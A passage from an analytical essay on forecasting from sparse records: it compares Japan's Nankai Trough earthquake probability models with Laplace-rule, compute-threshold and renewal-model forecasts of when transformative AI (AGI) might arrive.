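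The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the first two uplifts have standard deviations of about half a meter. Moving the 1707 uplift one standard deviation up or down gives a wait of 64 to 114 years when the calculation uses that earthquake alone. A 2024 paper by Hashimoto and colleagues had drawn attention to the error in the 1707 figure. Critics also asked whether the forecast was too high because Japan used this model only for the Nankai Trough. In 2002, Jessica Murray and Paul Segall found that the model had failed to predict the timing of a long-awaited magnitude 6 earthquake, according to Stanford University's *Study casts doubt on validity of standard earthquake-prediction model* (2002).

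In September 2025 the government's Earthquake Research Committee replaced the 80% with two forecasts. One adds the time-predictable idea to the Brownian passage time model, so that both the loading and the size of each slip can vary, and it allows for errors in the uplift data. The other is the ordinary Brownian model that the committee uses for most offshore earthquakes. It uses only the dates of the six earthquakes since 1361, the period in which the committee thinks the record is complete, and not the harbor data. The table gives the values from the committee's January 2026 update, *長期評価による地震発生確率値の更新について*.

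| | With harbor uplift | Dates only |
|---|---|---|
| Average interval | 96.5 years | 117.4 years |
| Aperiodicity | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| Probability within 10 years | About 0% to 40% | 0.2% to 10% |
| Probability within 30 years | 60% to 90% or higher | 20% to 50% |

Each range is a 70% credible interval, so the model gives a 70% probability to values inside it. Most of the gap comes from the difference in the average interval. With the averages in the table, the ordinary Brownian formula gives about 77% and 39% over 30 years, so a 21-year difference in the assumed average roughly doubles the forecast.

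Kenji Satake recalls in the Seismological Society of Japan's *地震学的視点で捉える南海トラフ地震の臨時情報と防災対策のこれから* (2026) that the lower forecast, 6% to 30% from the Brownian model, had already appeared in the 2013 evaluation, but only in its explanatory notes. The main text gave only the time-predictable figure, so the committee updated that one each year. The committee moved the lower forecast into the main text after comments from experts and questions in parliament.

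The committee published both ranges because it could not say which model was scientifically better. JST's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), an account from Japan's science and technology agency, warns that merging them into "20–90% or higher" is wrong. Each range depends on its own model, and a merged range would hide that most of the uncertainty is about which model to use. Averaging would hide this too, and equal weights on 77% and 39% would give 58%, which falls in the gap between the two ranges. California's forecasters do average their models, so their headline figure is easier to use but conceals the disagreement.

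For planning, the committee strongly recommended telling residents that the danger is in the highest of its three ranks, which starts at 26%. Both forecasts get that rank, although the lower range begins below the cutoff. If officials need a number, the committee prefers them to stress the higher range, on the principle of acting when in doubt. This preference reflects a judgment that preparing too early is much less harmful than being caught unprepared. It isn't evidence that the higher forecast is more accurate.

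Communication experts had warned the committee that the lower figure might confuse people into thinking the risk had fallen, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's summary of their comments, *広報検討部会（第８回）における主なご指摘概要と対応の方向性案*. They also doubted that the public wanted to know about models, since people care about whether they should do anything differently.

Takashi Namba, the mayor of Shizuoka, called the gap "extremely confusing", according to Tokyo Weekender. Tatsuya Ito, the mayor of Tokoname, worried that the wider range would make residents less careful. Officials in Wakayama also feared confusion, and those in Kochi said they would probably focus on the higher probability.

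The January 2026 update left both 30-year ranges unchanged. In July, *Japan’s deadliest fault line shifts, frustrating megaquake forecasts* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reported a seabed study that found the locked part of the fault far more changeable than scientists had believed. If so, both models may be too simple, and neither range allows for that. The same month, the summary line of *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (2026), a Kyodo story in the South China Morning Post, gave the government's probability as 60% to 90% or higher and left out the lower range.

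## How the choice of trial changes the answer

Both of Japan's Nankai earthquake forecasts measure the wait in years, which makes sense because plate motion loads the fault at a nearly steady rate. AI research, however, has sped up enormously since 1956, so a forecaster who counts past failures to build transformative AI has to decide when to start counting and whether to count years, researchers' work or computing power. These choices can change the forecast by a factor of ten, while counting days instead of years makes almost no difference after 70 years.

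### Moving the start date

The table applies the time-invariant Laplace rule to the ten years from 2026. Davidson considers all of these start dates except 2012.

| Start | Reason for starting there | Years without AGI | AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to express reasoning in symbols | 376 | 2.6% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 81 | 11% |
| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 12.5% |
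| 2000 | A brain's worth of computing power became affordable | 26 | 28% |
| 2012 | Deep learning took off | 14 | 42% |

The argument for starting in 1956 is that failure counts only once people are seriously trying. Others might start in 2000 on the grounds that AGI needs about as much computing power as a brain, so earlier researchers could not have succeeded, however good their ideas. The 2000 date depends on Davidson's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. By his figures, the price of computing fell about tenfold every six years from 1956 to 2020, so if the brain performs 100 times as many operations, the start moves to about 2012.

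A separate argument favors counting from 2012. That year, a neural network trained on graphics chips won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the field turned to the methods behind today's systems. If AGI can come only from those methods, the decades researchers spent writing rules by hand are weak evidence about how much longer it will take.

Starting the count in 2012 is a problem because people choose that year for what happened next. One could equally start with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which would give a ten-year probability of 71%. Someone who had restarted the count with the expert systems boom around 1980 would have said in 1985 that AGI had a 67% chance of arriving by 1995. A forecaster who restarts at every breakthrough never has a long record, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula is too aggressive when the record is short.

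Very early starts have the opposite problem, because they count centuries of slow progress in full. Davidson's weighting by technological progress counts the period from 5000 BC to 1956 as 139 modern years. Adding these to the 70 years since Dartmouth lowers the estimate from 12.5% to 4.6%. Weighting by economic growth instead adds 220 years and lowers it to 3.3%.

The start date matters much less to someone who initially expected AGI to be hard. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the ten-year forecast is 2.6% for a 1956 start, 3.0% for 2000 and 3.1% for 2012.

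### Counting effort instead of years

Instead of moving the start, a forecaster can count the effort itself. Suppose researchers have used a total input C so far, measured in researcher-years or in computing operations, without producing AGI. The time-invariant rule works for any quantity, so the probability that they still have not succeeded when the total reaches C′ is C/C′. If the total grows by a factor g each year, then C′ = gC after one year, and the probability of AGI within that year is

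1 − C/(gC) = 1 − 1/g.

C cancels, so the probability is the same every year, however many years pass without transformative AI. Each such year lowers the estimated chance per unit of input by a factor of g, but the next year has g times as many units, which exactly offsets the drop.

If researcher-years grow by 10% a year, the probability of AGI is 9% a year and 61% over ten years. If computing power grows fourfold a year, the probability is 75% a year. Fourfold growth is plausible, since Anthropic's spending on computing is rising that fast, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But few people would accept a 75% chance of AGI in the next twelve months. That is more than twice Christiano's forecast of one in three, which is among the most aggressive ever made.

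The absence of AGI so far is also strong evidence against this method. The computing power used to train notable AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. At that rate, the method would have put the probability of no AGI in the 14 years from 2012 at about one in a billion. If it instead counts researcher-years, growing by 10% a year since 1956, the probability is 1 in 790. These calculations show that equal amounts of effort do not bring equal chances of success, but not that effort is the wrong thing to count.

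### Counting percentage increases

Davidson avoids the problem by defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. Going from 100 to 101 then counts as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000.

He justifies this with a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of technology, L the number of researchers and R the total researcher-years so far. Technology improves at the rate

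dA/dt = δLA^φ,

where δ is a constant and φ describes whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. In many fields the number of researchers has grown exponentially while technology has improved at a roughly constant percentage rate, which suggests that φ is below 1. The solution is then

A = kRᵐ, with m = 1/(1 − φ) and k constant.

A 1% increase in researcher-years therefore always raises technology by about m%. If φ is 1/2, for example, m is 2 and technology rises by 2.01%.

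The answer also depends heavily on Davidson's assumption that each 1% improvement in AI technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He assumes this because nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI will take. Treating each researcher-year as a trial instead would put nearly all the probability within one or two orders of magnitude of effort, which would take about 20 years to cover with exponential growth. Someone with a good argument for a particular amount of effort could reasonably reject Davidson's assumption, but few people claim to have one.

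When researcher-years grow at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of 1% increases. Counting these increases is then like counting years, except that faster growth means more trials per year. Each further failure lowers the forecast.

### Fixing the first-trial probability for people and for compute

A forecaster cannot use a first-trial probability of 1/300 for every kind of trial, because a trial defined as a 1% increase in researcher-years may last a month or a year. Davidson wants switching from years to researcher-years to change the forecast only if the AI field is growing unusually fast or slowly, so he chooses a first-trial probability that gives a field growing at a typical rate the same forecast under both definitions. His typical rate is 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014.

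For AI he uses 11%, based mainly on the growth in peer-reviewed papers over 20 years. One year of AI research then counts as ln 1.11/ln 1.043, or about 2.5 typical years. The 70 years since Dartmouth become 174 and the next ten become 25. With 299 virtual failures, the probability of AGI within ten years of 2026 is

25/(299 + 174 + 25) = 5.0%,

compared with 2.6% when a trial is a calendar year. Papers are an imperfect measure of people, and other sources put the growth anywhere from 3% to 21%. Across that range, his probability for 2036 runs from 3.2% to 11%.

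When trials are measured in computing power (compute), each one is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to train an AI system. Davidson sets the first-trial probability in several ways, one of which converts from researcher-years. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, which is about five and a half halvings. Researcher-years roughly doubled in that time, so he treats one doubling of researcher-years as equivalent to five doublings of compute. The evidence for this ratio comes from a single test. If he assumes heavy spending on compute, a ratio of 1 gives a 22% probability of AGI by 2036, and a ratio of 10 gives 8%.

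Davidson's other methods are based on biology. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30, and the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history performed perhaps 10⁴¹. One method assigns a 50% chance to AGI arriving by the time a training run reaches the lifetime figure, and starts counting from the number of operations a dollar bought in 1956. Another assigns a 50% chance by the evolutionary figure but starts counting at 10²¹ operations, about what a brain performs in two weeks, because developers would need at least that much computation to test an AGI. The last spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹, and leaves 20% for higher amounts. Davidson considers these hypotheses speculative and does not literally believe any of them.

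The table gives his 2021 results for AGI by 2036.

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The late start is 2000, except for compute, where it is the point when brain-scale computing became affordable. A late start matters more in the lower rows because faster growth means more failed trials since 1956, and starting late excludes most of them. The central and high figures for compute already give half the weight to a late start, which explains part of the gap between 8% and 15%.

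### The compute forecast with current growth rates

Davidson's starting point was GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ operations. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is now xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. This is 500 times the lifetime figure. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a rate that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave in November 2026.

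Growth that fast cannot last ten years. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $500 million now would cost about $138 trillion in ten years, more than the world economy produces in a year. About a third of the growth since 2018 has also come from training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027. Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that buying up to a billion dollars' worth of chips takes about half a year, whereas building a very large data center with its own power plant takes two to three years.

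The leading companies' computing power has so far grown faster than the world's supply of chips because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that once their share is large, their growth will depend more directly on total production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If spending on the largest training run stopped rising, cheaper chips would still increase its compute by 49% a year.

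The table repeats Davidson's four calculations for the ten years from 2026, starting from Grok 4 and using these three growth rates.

| How the first-trial probability is set | 5-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | 1.49-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted from researcher-years | 13% | 8% | 3% |
| Even odds by a human lifetime's compute | 15% | 9% | 4% |
| Even odds by evolution's compute | 21% | 13% | 6% |
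| Spread evenly up to evolution's compute | 36% | 21% | 9% |
| Average | 21% | 13% | 6% |

The middle column is the most plausible. At 2.5-fold growth, the $500 million run would cost about $90 billion after ten years, which is huge but not impossible. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of those in 2025, or about four times as much each year. If that trend holds until 2030 and compute then grows only because chips get cheaper, total growth over the ten years is slightly below the middle column's.

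A slowdown thus lowers the forecast about as much as switching to a different biological assumption. An error in the size of today's largest training run matters far less. If a company has secretly trained a model with ten times the compute of Grok 4, the 13% at the top left would hardly change.

The method breaks down if the largest run stops growing, because there would be no new trials and the forecast would be zero, even if thousands of researchers kept finding better algorithms. The researcher-year count has a milder version of this flaw. If the number of researchers levels off, each 1% increase in the count takes longer than the last, but new trials still occur.

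### Whether progress follows time, people or compute

We cannot tell from the absence of AGI whether to count calendar years, researcher-years or compute as trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 for calendar years, the chance of reaching 2026 without AGI was 81%. It was 63% for researcher-years and 57% for compute converted from researcher-years. The absence of AGI is therefore only 1.4 times as likely if we count calendar years as if we count compute.

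The best argument for using calendar years as trials is that they require the fewest assumptions. Davidson took the first-trial probability from the history of other technologies, which is measured in years, and each conversion to another unit adds a guess. Some work also takes time however many people do it, because one result has to come before the next. If the choice of 1/300 already allowed for AI's rapid growth, switching from years to another unit would count that growth twice.

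Researcher-years, unlike calendar years, account for the size of the field, and thousands of researchers should make more progress in a year than ten. But a researcher-year is becoming harder to define. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR tentatively attributed most of a recent acceleration in the company's research to AI, and no count of people or papers includes that work. If total research effort, human and AI together, grew by 50% a year instead of 11%, the ten-year forecast would rise from 5% to 17%.

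The case for compute is that AI's abilities have closely followed it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that METR's time horizon and training compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. From this and a model in which spending on compute also improves algorithms, they derive that the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of compute. Under OpenAI's projection of its own compute, AI would then reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than if the horizon trend simply continued.

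That result depends on the model as well as the data. When two quantities both grow exponentially, their growth rates are in proportion whether or not one causes the other. This applies to the number of AI papers, which was also growing exponentially, and to any quantity that doubles at regular intervals. The explanations can be separated only if one input changes pace while the others don't. Whitfill and colleagues also report some experimental evidence, which they describe as limited.

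AI progress may already have sped up without faster growth in training compute. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. METR's time horizon has also begun to double faster. Training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year. If the size of the largest training run determined the rate of progress, neither measure should have sped up. This is moderate evidence against measuring trials by that quantity alone, but not against using compute in general, because companies also use compute for experiments and for letting models reason for longer.

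A slowdown in compute growth would be a better test of which trial to use. If growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year and capabilities kept improving at the same pace, that would favor defining trials by people or time. If progress slowed in proportion, the case for compute would be much stronger than it is now.

### Counting the people who ask

Another proposal, mentioned earlier with Gott's random moment, is to count the people who ask when AGI will arrive. Suppose you are equally likely to be any of the people who will ask before AGI arrives. If N people have asked so far, the probability that AGI has still not arrived when the total reaches N′ is N/N′. If the total doubles every five years, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years and a 75% chance within ten.

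One argument for using doublings rather than years is that if everyone who asks predicted that AGI would arrive within one doubling, half of them would be right, whatever the true date. A rule based on years doesn't guarantee its users that success rate.

But the guarantee applies to the whole crowd, and a forecaster in 2026 doesn't know whether a much larger crowd is still to come. The formula is also the same as the one for raw effort, so as long as interest grows steadily, no amount of failure lowers the forecast. It is unclear who belongs in the count, which could include a few hundred forecasters or a billion chatbot users. Unlike researchers and computers, interest in AGI doesn't help build it. Interest is at best an indirect sign of funding and progress, which a forecaster can measure directly.

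### One kind of trial or several

Davidson gives equal weight to trials defined by calendar years, researcher-years and compute. He thinks the extra information in the last two roughly balances the extra speculation they involve. With 2.5-fold growth in compute, the three definitions give a 2.6%, 5.0% and 13% chance of AGI within ten years of 2026, respectively, for an average of 6.8%. Updating the weights to reflect the absence of AGI so far, as he recommends, lowers the average by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

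Averaging the three forecasts is better than choosing one, since the evidence for each choice of trial is weak. But the average is less balanced than it looks, because nearly two-thirds of the 6.8% comes from compute, the most speculative of the three. Averaging also amounts to assuming that exactly one input matters and we don't know which, when very likely several matter at once. Davidson suggests that future work could define a trial as a 1% increase in a combination of labor and compute. The forecast would then allow for more researchers partly making up for a shortage of chips, which an average of separate forecasts does not.

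The average is least useful to someone whose decision would change one of the inputs. Suppose a government is considering a limit on training runs that would cut the growth of compute from 2.5-fold to 1.49-fold a year. The compute forecast would fall by more than half, from 13% to 6%, and the other two would not change. The average would fall from 6.8% to 4.5%, which could be mistaken for a modest but dependable delay. Whether the limit would delay AGI depends almost entirely on which of the three forecasts is most accurate.

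## Whether a long wait brings the event nearer

In 1989 the seismologists Davis, Jackson and Kagan found that a longer wait since the last earthquake can mean a longer expected wait until the next, if the intervals between earthquakes follow a lognormal distribution, as forecasters often assumed. The result was awkward because the plates keep adding stress to a fault, so each quiet year should bring it closer to breaking.

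Forecasters of AGI also disagree about whether a long wait brings the event nearer. The time-invariant Laplace rule lowers the estimated hazard with each year that passes without AGI, while a Brownian model with a mean wait of 100 years from 1956 has so far raised it. If AGI has still not arrived by 2036, a forecaster using the Laplace rule will think it further off than in 2026, and one using the Brownian model will think it closer.

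### Thin tails and fat tails

Sornette and Knopoff (1997), in *The Paradox of the Expected Time until the Next Earthquake*, worked out when each answer is right. With S(t) as the survival probability, the expected further wait after t quiet years is

m(t) = ∫_t^∞ S(u) du ÷ S(t).

If h(t) is the hazard, this changes at the rate

dm/dt = h(t)m(t) − 1.

The −1 accounts for the year that has passed. The other term is positive because a year without the event rules out the shorter waits, which raises the average of those that remain. In a Poisson process with mean wait μ, the hazard is 1/μ and the expected further wait is μ, so their product is 1 and the two terms cancel.

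After a long wait, the expected further wait shrinks if long intervals become rare faster than in an exponential distribution, and lengthens if they become rare more slowly. Sornette and Knopoff give results for a dozen distributions, and the table shows the main ones.

| Distribution of intervals | Expected further wait, early on | Expected further wait, later |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (Poisson process) | No change | No change |
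| Uniform up to a maximum | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Half of a bell curve | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Weibull with a rising hazard | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Weibull with a falling hazard | Lengthens | Lengthens |
| Lognormal | Shrinks | Lengthens |
| Power law above a minimum | Shrinks until the minimum | Lengthens |
| Power law with a maximum as well | Lengthens once past the minimum | Shrinks near the maximum |

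If the intervals between earthquakes follow a lognormal distribution, the expected further wait first shortens and then lengthens as quiet years pass. With a mean interval of 100 years and an aperiodicity of 0.53, it falls from 100 years just after an earthquake to 49 years once about 125 years have passed without another. It then rises, and is 55 years once 265 quiet years have passed.

In *Statistical Features of Earthquake Temporal Occurrence*, the physicist Álvaro Corral mentions a waiting subway passenger who is confident that the next train is approaching. That confidence should grow for the first few minutes, but after an hour the passenger should start to suspect that the line is closed.

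The Brownian model, which is not in the table, ends up close to neutral. With an aperiodicity of 0.5, the expected further wait falls from the mean interval, μ, to a little under half of μ by the time μ has passed. It then hardly changes, so a fault that is twice as overdue as another is not expected to rupture much sooner.

The answer for long waits depends on the part of the distribution where data are scarcest. In the lognormal example, only 1.4% of intervals last 265 years. The problem is worse if intervals might have a maximum length. Suppose intervals follow a power law with an exponent of 3 and a minimum of one year. After 90 years without an event, the expected further wait is 45 years, but it is less than five if no interval can exceed 100 years. Fewer than two intervals in a million reach 90 years with or without that limit, so no realistic record could show which version is right.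 Sornette and Knopoff add that a longer interval can disprove a maximum inferred from past ones.

### What earthquake records show

Across whole regions, a longer wait seems to make the next earthquake more distant. In *Time-Decreasing Hazard and Increasing Time until the Next Earthquake*, Corral used two worldwide catalogs and several regional ones, covering areas from 18 km across to the entire globe. As time passed since the last earthquake, the hazard fell and the expected further wait grew. Earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or above strike somewhere in the world about six times a year. Just after one, the expected wait for the next is about 2 months. After two months without another, it is 2.2 months, and after a year it would be 2.4 months.

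This does not refute the renewal models, because those describe single faults. Corral also counts aftershocks. One earthquake often sets off others nearby, so a region that has just had one is more likely than usual to have another soon, and a long quiet period suggests the latest burst is over.

Evidence about narrower zones is mixed. In *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, Kagan and Jackson (1991) tested a 1979 forecast that ranked zones around the Pacific by their potential for large earthquakes. More than 40 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or above struck in the following decade, and based on the results, Kagan and Jackson rejected the idea that a long quiet period makes a large earthquake more likely.

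The Wrightwood site on the San Andreas Fault provides evidence on the other side. The USGS (2017) reports 29 ruptures there in 3,000 years, about a century apart on average. They are more regular than clustered, and only four intervals were longer than the current one, which began in 1857. The USGS concludes that a large earthquake is likely in the not-too-distant future. Having only four longer intervals is weak evidence of regularity by itself, since a Poisson process with the same mean would produce about six in 28, so the case for regularity depends on the pattern of all the dates.

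The regional and single-fault results suggest different comparisons for AGI. If breakthroughs set off further breakthroughs, as earthquakes set off aftershocks, a long lull in AI research would suggest that AGI is further off. But the 70 years without AGI have not been such a lull, because smaller breakthroughs have continued.

### Learning the timescale from the wait itself

Corral gives a different explanation for the 1989 result. Davis, Jackson and Kagan had re-estimated the parameters of their curve as the wait grew, and a longer wait makes the typical interval look longer. Sornette and Knopoff show that this happens even in a Poisson process, which has no memory only if the forecaster already knows the rate. With n − 1 completed intervals and t quiet years since the last earthquake, their estimate of the mean is

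(t + the sum of the completed intervals)/n.

If ten completed intervals average 100 years and the current one has lasted 70, the estimate is 1,070/11, or about 97 years. Each further year without the event adds about a month. With no completed intervals, n is 1 and the estimate is t, the time elapsed so far. For AGI that is 70 years, and each further year without it adds a full year.

Sornette and Knopoff's formula treats the current interval as if it ended today. If we instead used a likelihood that treats the interval as still open, we would divide by 10 instead of 11 in the example, and with no completed intervals we would get an infinite mean, or a rate of zero. Their estimate therefore includes the same virtual success that Laplace's rule adds.

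A long wait can also lengthen the estimated mean interval in a renewal model. An earlier analysis of the Brigham City segment of Utah's Wasatch fault found a mean interval of 1,282 years and an aperiodicity of 0.11. Ellsworth and colleagues got 1,476 years and 0.31, and attribute both increases to the length of the current open interval. In the Brownian model, the hazard on a long-overdue fault settles at 1/(2μα²), where μ is the mean interval and α is the aperiodicity. This is 3.2% a year with the earlier estimates and 0.35% with the later ones, mostly because of the higher aperiodicity. The same long gap that makes the fault look overdue also weakens the reason for expecting its earthquakes at regular intervals.

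For AGI there are no completed intervals to hold the estimate in place, and the two effects can cancel exactly. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the hazard rises in a particular way but has no idea how fast. Write the probability of no arrival by time t as G(rt), where G is the known shape and r is the unknown speed. With a prior proportional to r^(a−1), the overall probability of no arrival by time T is proportional to

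∫₀^∞ r^(a−1) G(rT) dr.

Substituting u = rT turns this into T^(−a) multiplied by an integral that does not contain T. Dividing the value at T + t by the value at T gives

(T/(T + t))^a,

whatever the shape G, provided that the integral is finite.

With a uniform prior over speeds, a is 1 and the chance of AGI within ten years of 2026 is 12.5% under both a Poisson process and a Brownian model. The Brownian forecast depended heavily on the assumed mean, but averaging over all possible means gives the same answer as elapsed time alone. A forecaster who believes that something like strain builds up before AGI, but knows nothing about its timescale, should still think AGI is further away the longer the wait has been. This strengthens Caves's argument that any known timescale belongs in the prior, because here only a known timescale can make a long wait count in favor of an early arrival.

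In *The Lindy Effect*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about things that wear out. He considers a hazard of kt^β after t years, where k is unknown and every value up to some maximum is equally likely. For long waits, the estimated hazard approaches (β + 1)/t. If the true hazard rises linearly (β = 1), the estimate after 70 years is 2.9% a year, twice the 1.4% for a constant hazard, and the chance of arrival within the next ten years is 23%. The estimate still falls every year, even though the true hazard is rising.

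Ord finds that this effect fades if the forecaster is certain that k is above some positive value, since the estimate then can't keep falling, and that it disappears if the hazard grows exponentially. In that case the estimate settles at the growth rate, so a hazard that grows by 10% a year leads to a steady estimate of about 9.5% a year. Counting raw researcher-years that grow by 10% a year gives nearly the same result, because in both cases the growth rate is a timescale that the forecaster knows from outside the record.

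### Compute as the strain

Several things that build up in AI research could correspond to strain on a fault, including computing power, better algorithms, data and trained researchers. Compute is the easiest to measure. Suppose AGI arrives when the largest training run passes some unknown size. AI forecasters can then see how large training runs have become but are uncertain about the threshold. Earthquake forecasters cannot see the strain itself, but they can use past ruptures to estimate how long it usually takes to build up.

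Let the threshold lie somewhere in the next R factors of ten, with every factor equally likely, and let compute grow by g factors of ten a year. Each year then uses up g of the range. If AGI has not arrived before year n, the chance that it arrives in that year is

g/(R − g(n − 1)).

The table uses a growth rate of about fourfold a year, or 0.6 factors of ten, which is between the recent pace and the slower pace that chip supply may impose. This rate and both ranges are illustrative.

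| | Range of 12 factors of ten | Range of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in year 1 | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Chance in year 5, if not before | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Chance in year 10, if not before | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| Chance in year 15, if not before | 17% | 3.8% |
| Chance within ten years | 50% | 25% |

With a range of 12, the hazard nearly doubles over ten years without the event, because that wait rules out half of the possible thresholds. The expected further wait falls from ten years to five, as in Sornette and Knopoff's uniform case. Doubling the range halves the first-year and ten-year figures and makes the hazard rise much more slowly.

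The hazard rises in this model because the forecaster is certain that AGI needs no more than R factors of ten. Steady growth in compute would not be enough by itself. The next table keeps the same growth in compute and the same 5% chance in the first year, and changes only the forecaster's belief about how much compute AGI needs if it does not arrive that year.

| Belief about the compute needed | Year 10, if not before | Year 20, if not before | Within ten years |
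|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread over 12 factors of ten, with nothing beyond | 9.1% | 100% | 50% |
| No upper limit, and every further factor of ten has the same 8% chance of being enough | 5.0% | 5.0% | 40% |
| No upper limit, and a fat tail, as in Laplace's rule | 3.4% | 2.6% | 34% |

In the last row, the probability that AGI needs more than x further factors of ten in training compute is 11.4/(11.4 + x). The first and third forecasters assume the same growth in training runs, but after ten years without AGI, the first gives the following year a 10% chance and the third gives it 3.3%. They disagree about whether the wait has brought AGI nearer because they disagree about whether there is an upper limit on the compute it could need.

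### Whether there is an upper limit

The argument for a limit is that even crude methods ought to work with enough compute. Daniel Kokotajlo makes this argument in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an "OOM" is an order of magnitude, or factor of ten). He imagines that computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016, so that by 2020 developers could use about 10³⁵ operations on a project instead of 10²³. He describes five things they might build, such as a model the size of a human brain trained on thousands of games, or a simulated world in which intelligence evolves. He gives a 90% chance that transformative AI would result within five years.

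Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model put the median compute needed to train transformative AI near 10³⁵ operations, so it gave about a 50% chance that this amount would be enough. Kokotajlo, responding to the model, estimated that raising this chance to 80% would move the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

Neither distribution has a firm limit at 12 factors of ten. In the threshold model, spreading a 50% chance evenly over the first 12 factors gives the same figures for the first 20 years as a range of 24. After ten years without success, the chance of success in the next year has risen from 2.5% to 3.3%, but the chance that the first 12 factors will be enough has fallen from 50% to 33%. This helps explain why the same ten years could encourage one forecaster and discourage another.

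With Kokotajlo's 90%, the hazard climbs to 31% in year 20. If AGI has still not arrived by the end of that year, and the remaining 10% is spread over the next 12 factors of ten, the hazard drops to only 5% in year 21. The expectations of the passenger on the subway platform reverse in the same way when they decide that the line must be closed.

Evolution's compute, about 10⁴¹ operations, is a firmer candidate for an upper limit, since evolution produced human intelligence and repeating it should be enough. That is about 14 factors of ten above today's largest known training run, or 24 years of growth at 0.6 factors of ten a year. But the figure assumes that developers could simulate the animals' surroundings with little compute, and that evolution was not extraordinarily lucky. Kokotajlo acknowledges that 10³⁵ operations would be a million times too few to repeat evolution, and relies on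 developers finding shortcuts.

Knowing for certain that some amount of compute would be enough tells us little about smaller amounts. Someone could accept that 10⁴¹ operations would be enough and still think that anything below 10³⁵ has almost no chance. Their hazard would stay near zero for years and then rise steeply. The even spread assumes that each factor of ten is equally likely to contain the amount needed, which is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows only the two ends of the range. The performance of current systems is better evidence about the amounts closest to today's.

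### Several steps in sequence

A hazard can also rise without any limit on compute if AGI requires several achievements in sequence. Suppose there are four, each taking 25 years on average, with a constant hazard while researchers work on it. The sequence then takes 100 years on average and has an aperiodicity of 0.5, the same value that Ellsworth and colleagues proposed for faults.

In 1956, the chance of completing all four steps within ten years would have been less than 0.1%. After 70 years without AGI, the chance of completing them within the next ten years is 13%. Davidson also found a low initial chance when he modeled AGI this way, though he did not assume that the length of each step was known.

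The 13% figure applies to someone who has no idea how many of the steps are complete. If they can count the completed steps, the time since 1956 no longer affects the estimate.

| Steps left | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|
| Four | 0.1% |
| Three | 0.8% |
| Two | 6% |
| One | 33% |

On this model, elapsed time is only a rough guide to how many steps are complete. After seventy years, there is about a one-in-three chance that only the last step remains and a 9% chance that the first is still unfinished. Direct evidence about which abilities AI systems have or lack is a better guide.

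Counting the remaining steps is hard because there is no agreed list of them. Some people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, but the chess programs that beat the world champion were of little use for anything else. If completing a step tends to reveal another that nobody had listed, the number remaining may not fall, so the hazard may not rise.

### Where the comparison with faults breaks down

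Progress in AI accumulates, as strain does on a locked fault, and this is the strongest part of the comparison. But transformative AI has never arrived before, so forecasters have to get the timescale from arguments like Kokotajlo's, which are much less secure than the dated layers in a trench dug across a fault.

Compute, unlike the load on a fault, can also grow faster or stall. In the threshold model with a range of 12, the chance of AGI in the eleventh year is 10% if growth continues. If spending leveled off and only cheaper chips added compute, the chance that year would be 2.9%. AGI would still need the same amount of compute, but reaching that amount would take much longer. Better algorithms can also lower the threshold. Kokotajlo's 12 factors of ten apply to the methods of 2020, and a decade of new ideas could remove several of them.

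An AGI forecast can change the rate of growth it depends on, whereas an earthquake forecast doesn't affect how fast the plates under California move. A widely believed 50% chance of AGI within ten years could lead investors to pay for faster growth, or governments to restrict it. In the threshold model, raising growth from 0.6 to 0.9 factors of ten a year increases the ten-year chance to 75%, and cutting it to 0.3 reduces the chance to 25%. A forecaster whose AGI estimates people act on therefore also has to predict how those people will respond.

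After an earthquake releases strain, the wait for the next one begins. The arrival of AGI, however, would leave the chips and algorithms in place, so other developers could probably build a second system soon afterwards. The timing of those later systems would be of almost no help in estimating how long the first should have taken. If the first system could prevent anyone from building another, there might never be a second. Either way, forecasters will see only one wait of this kind, and they will learn its length too late to use it in a forecast.

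## How forecasts from sparse records have turned out

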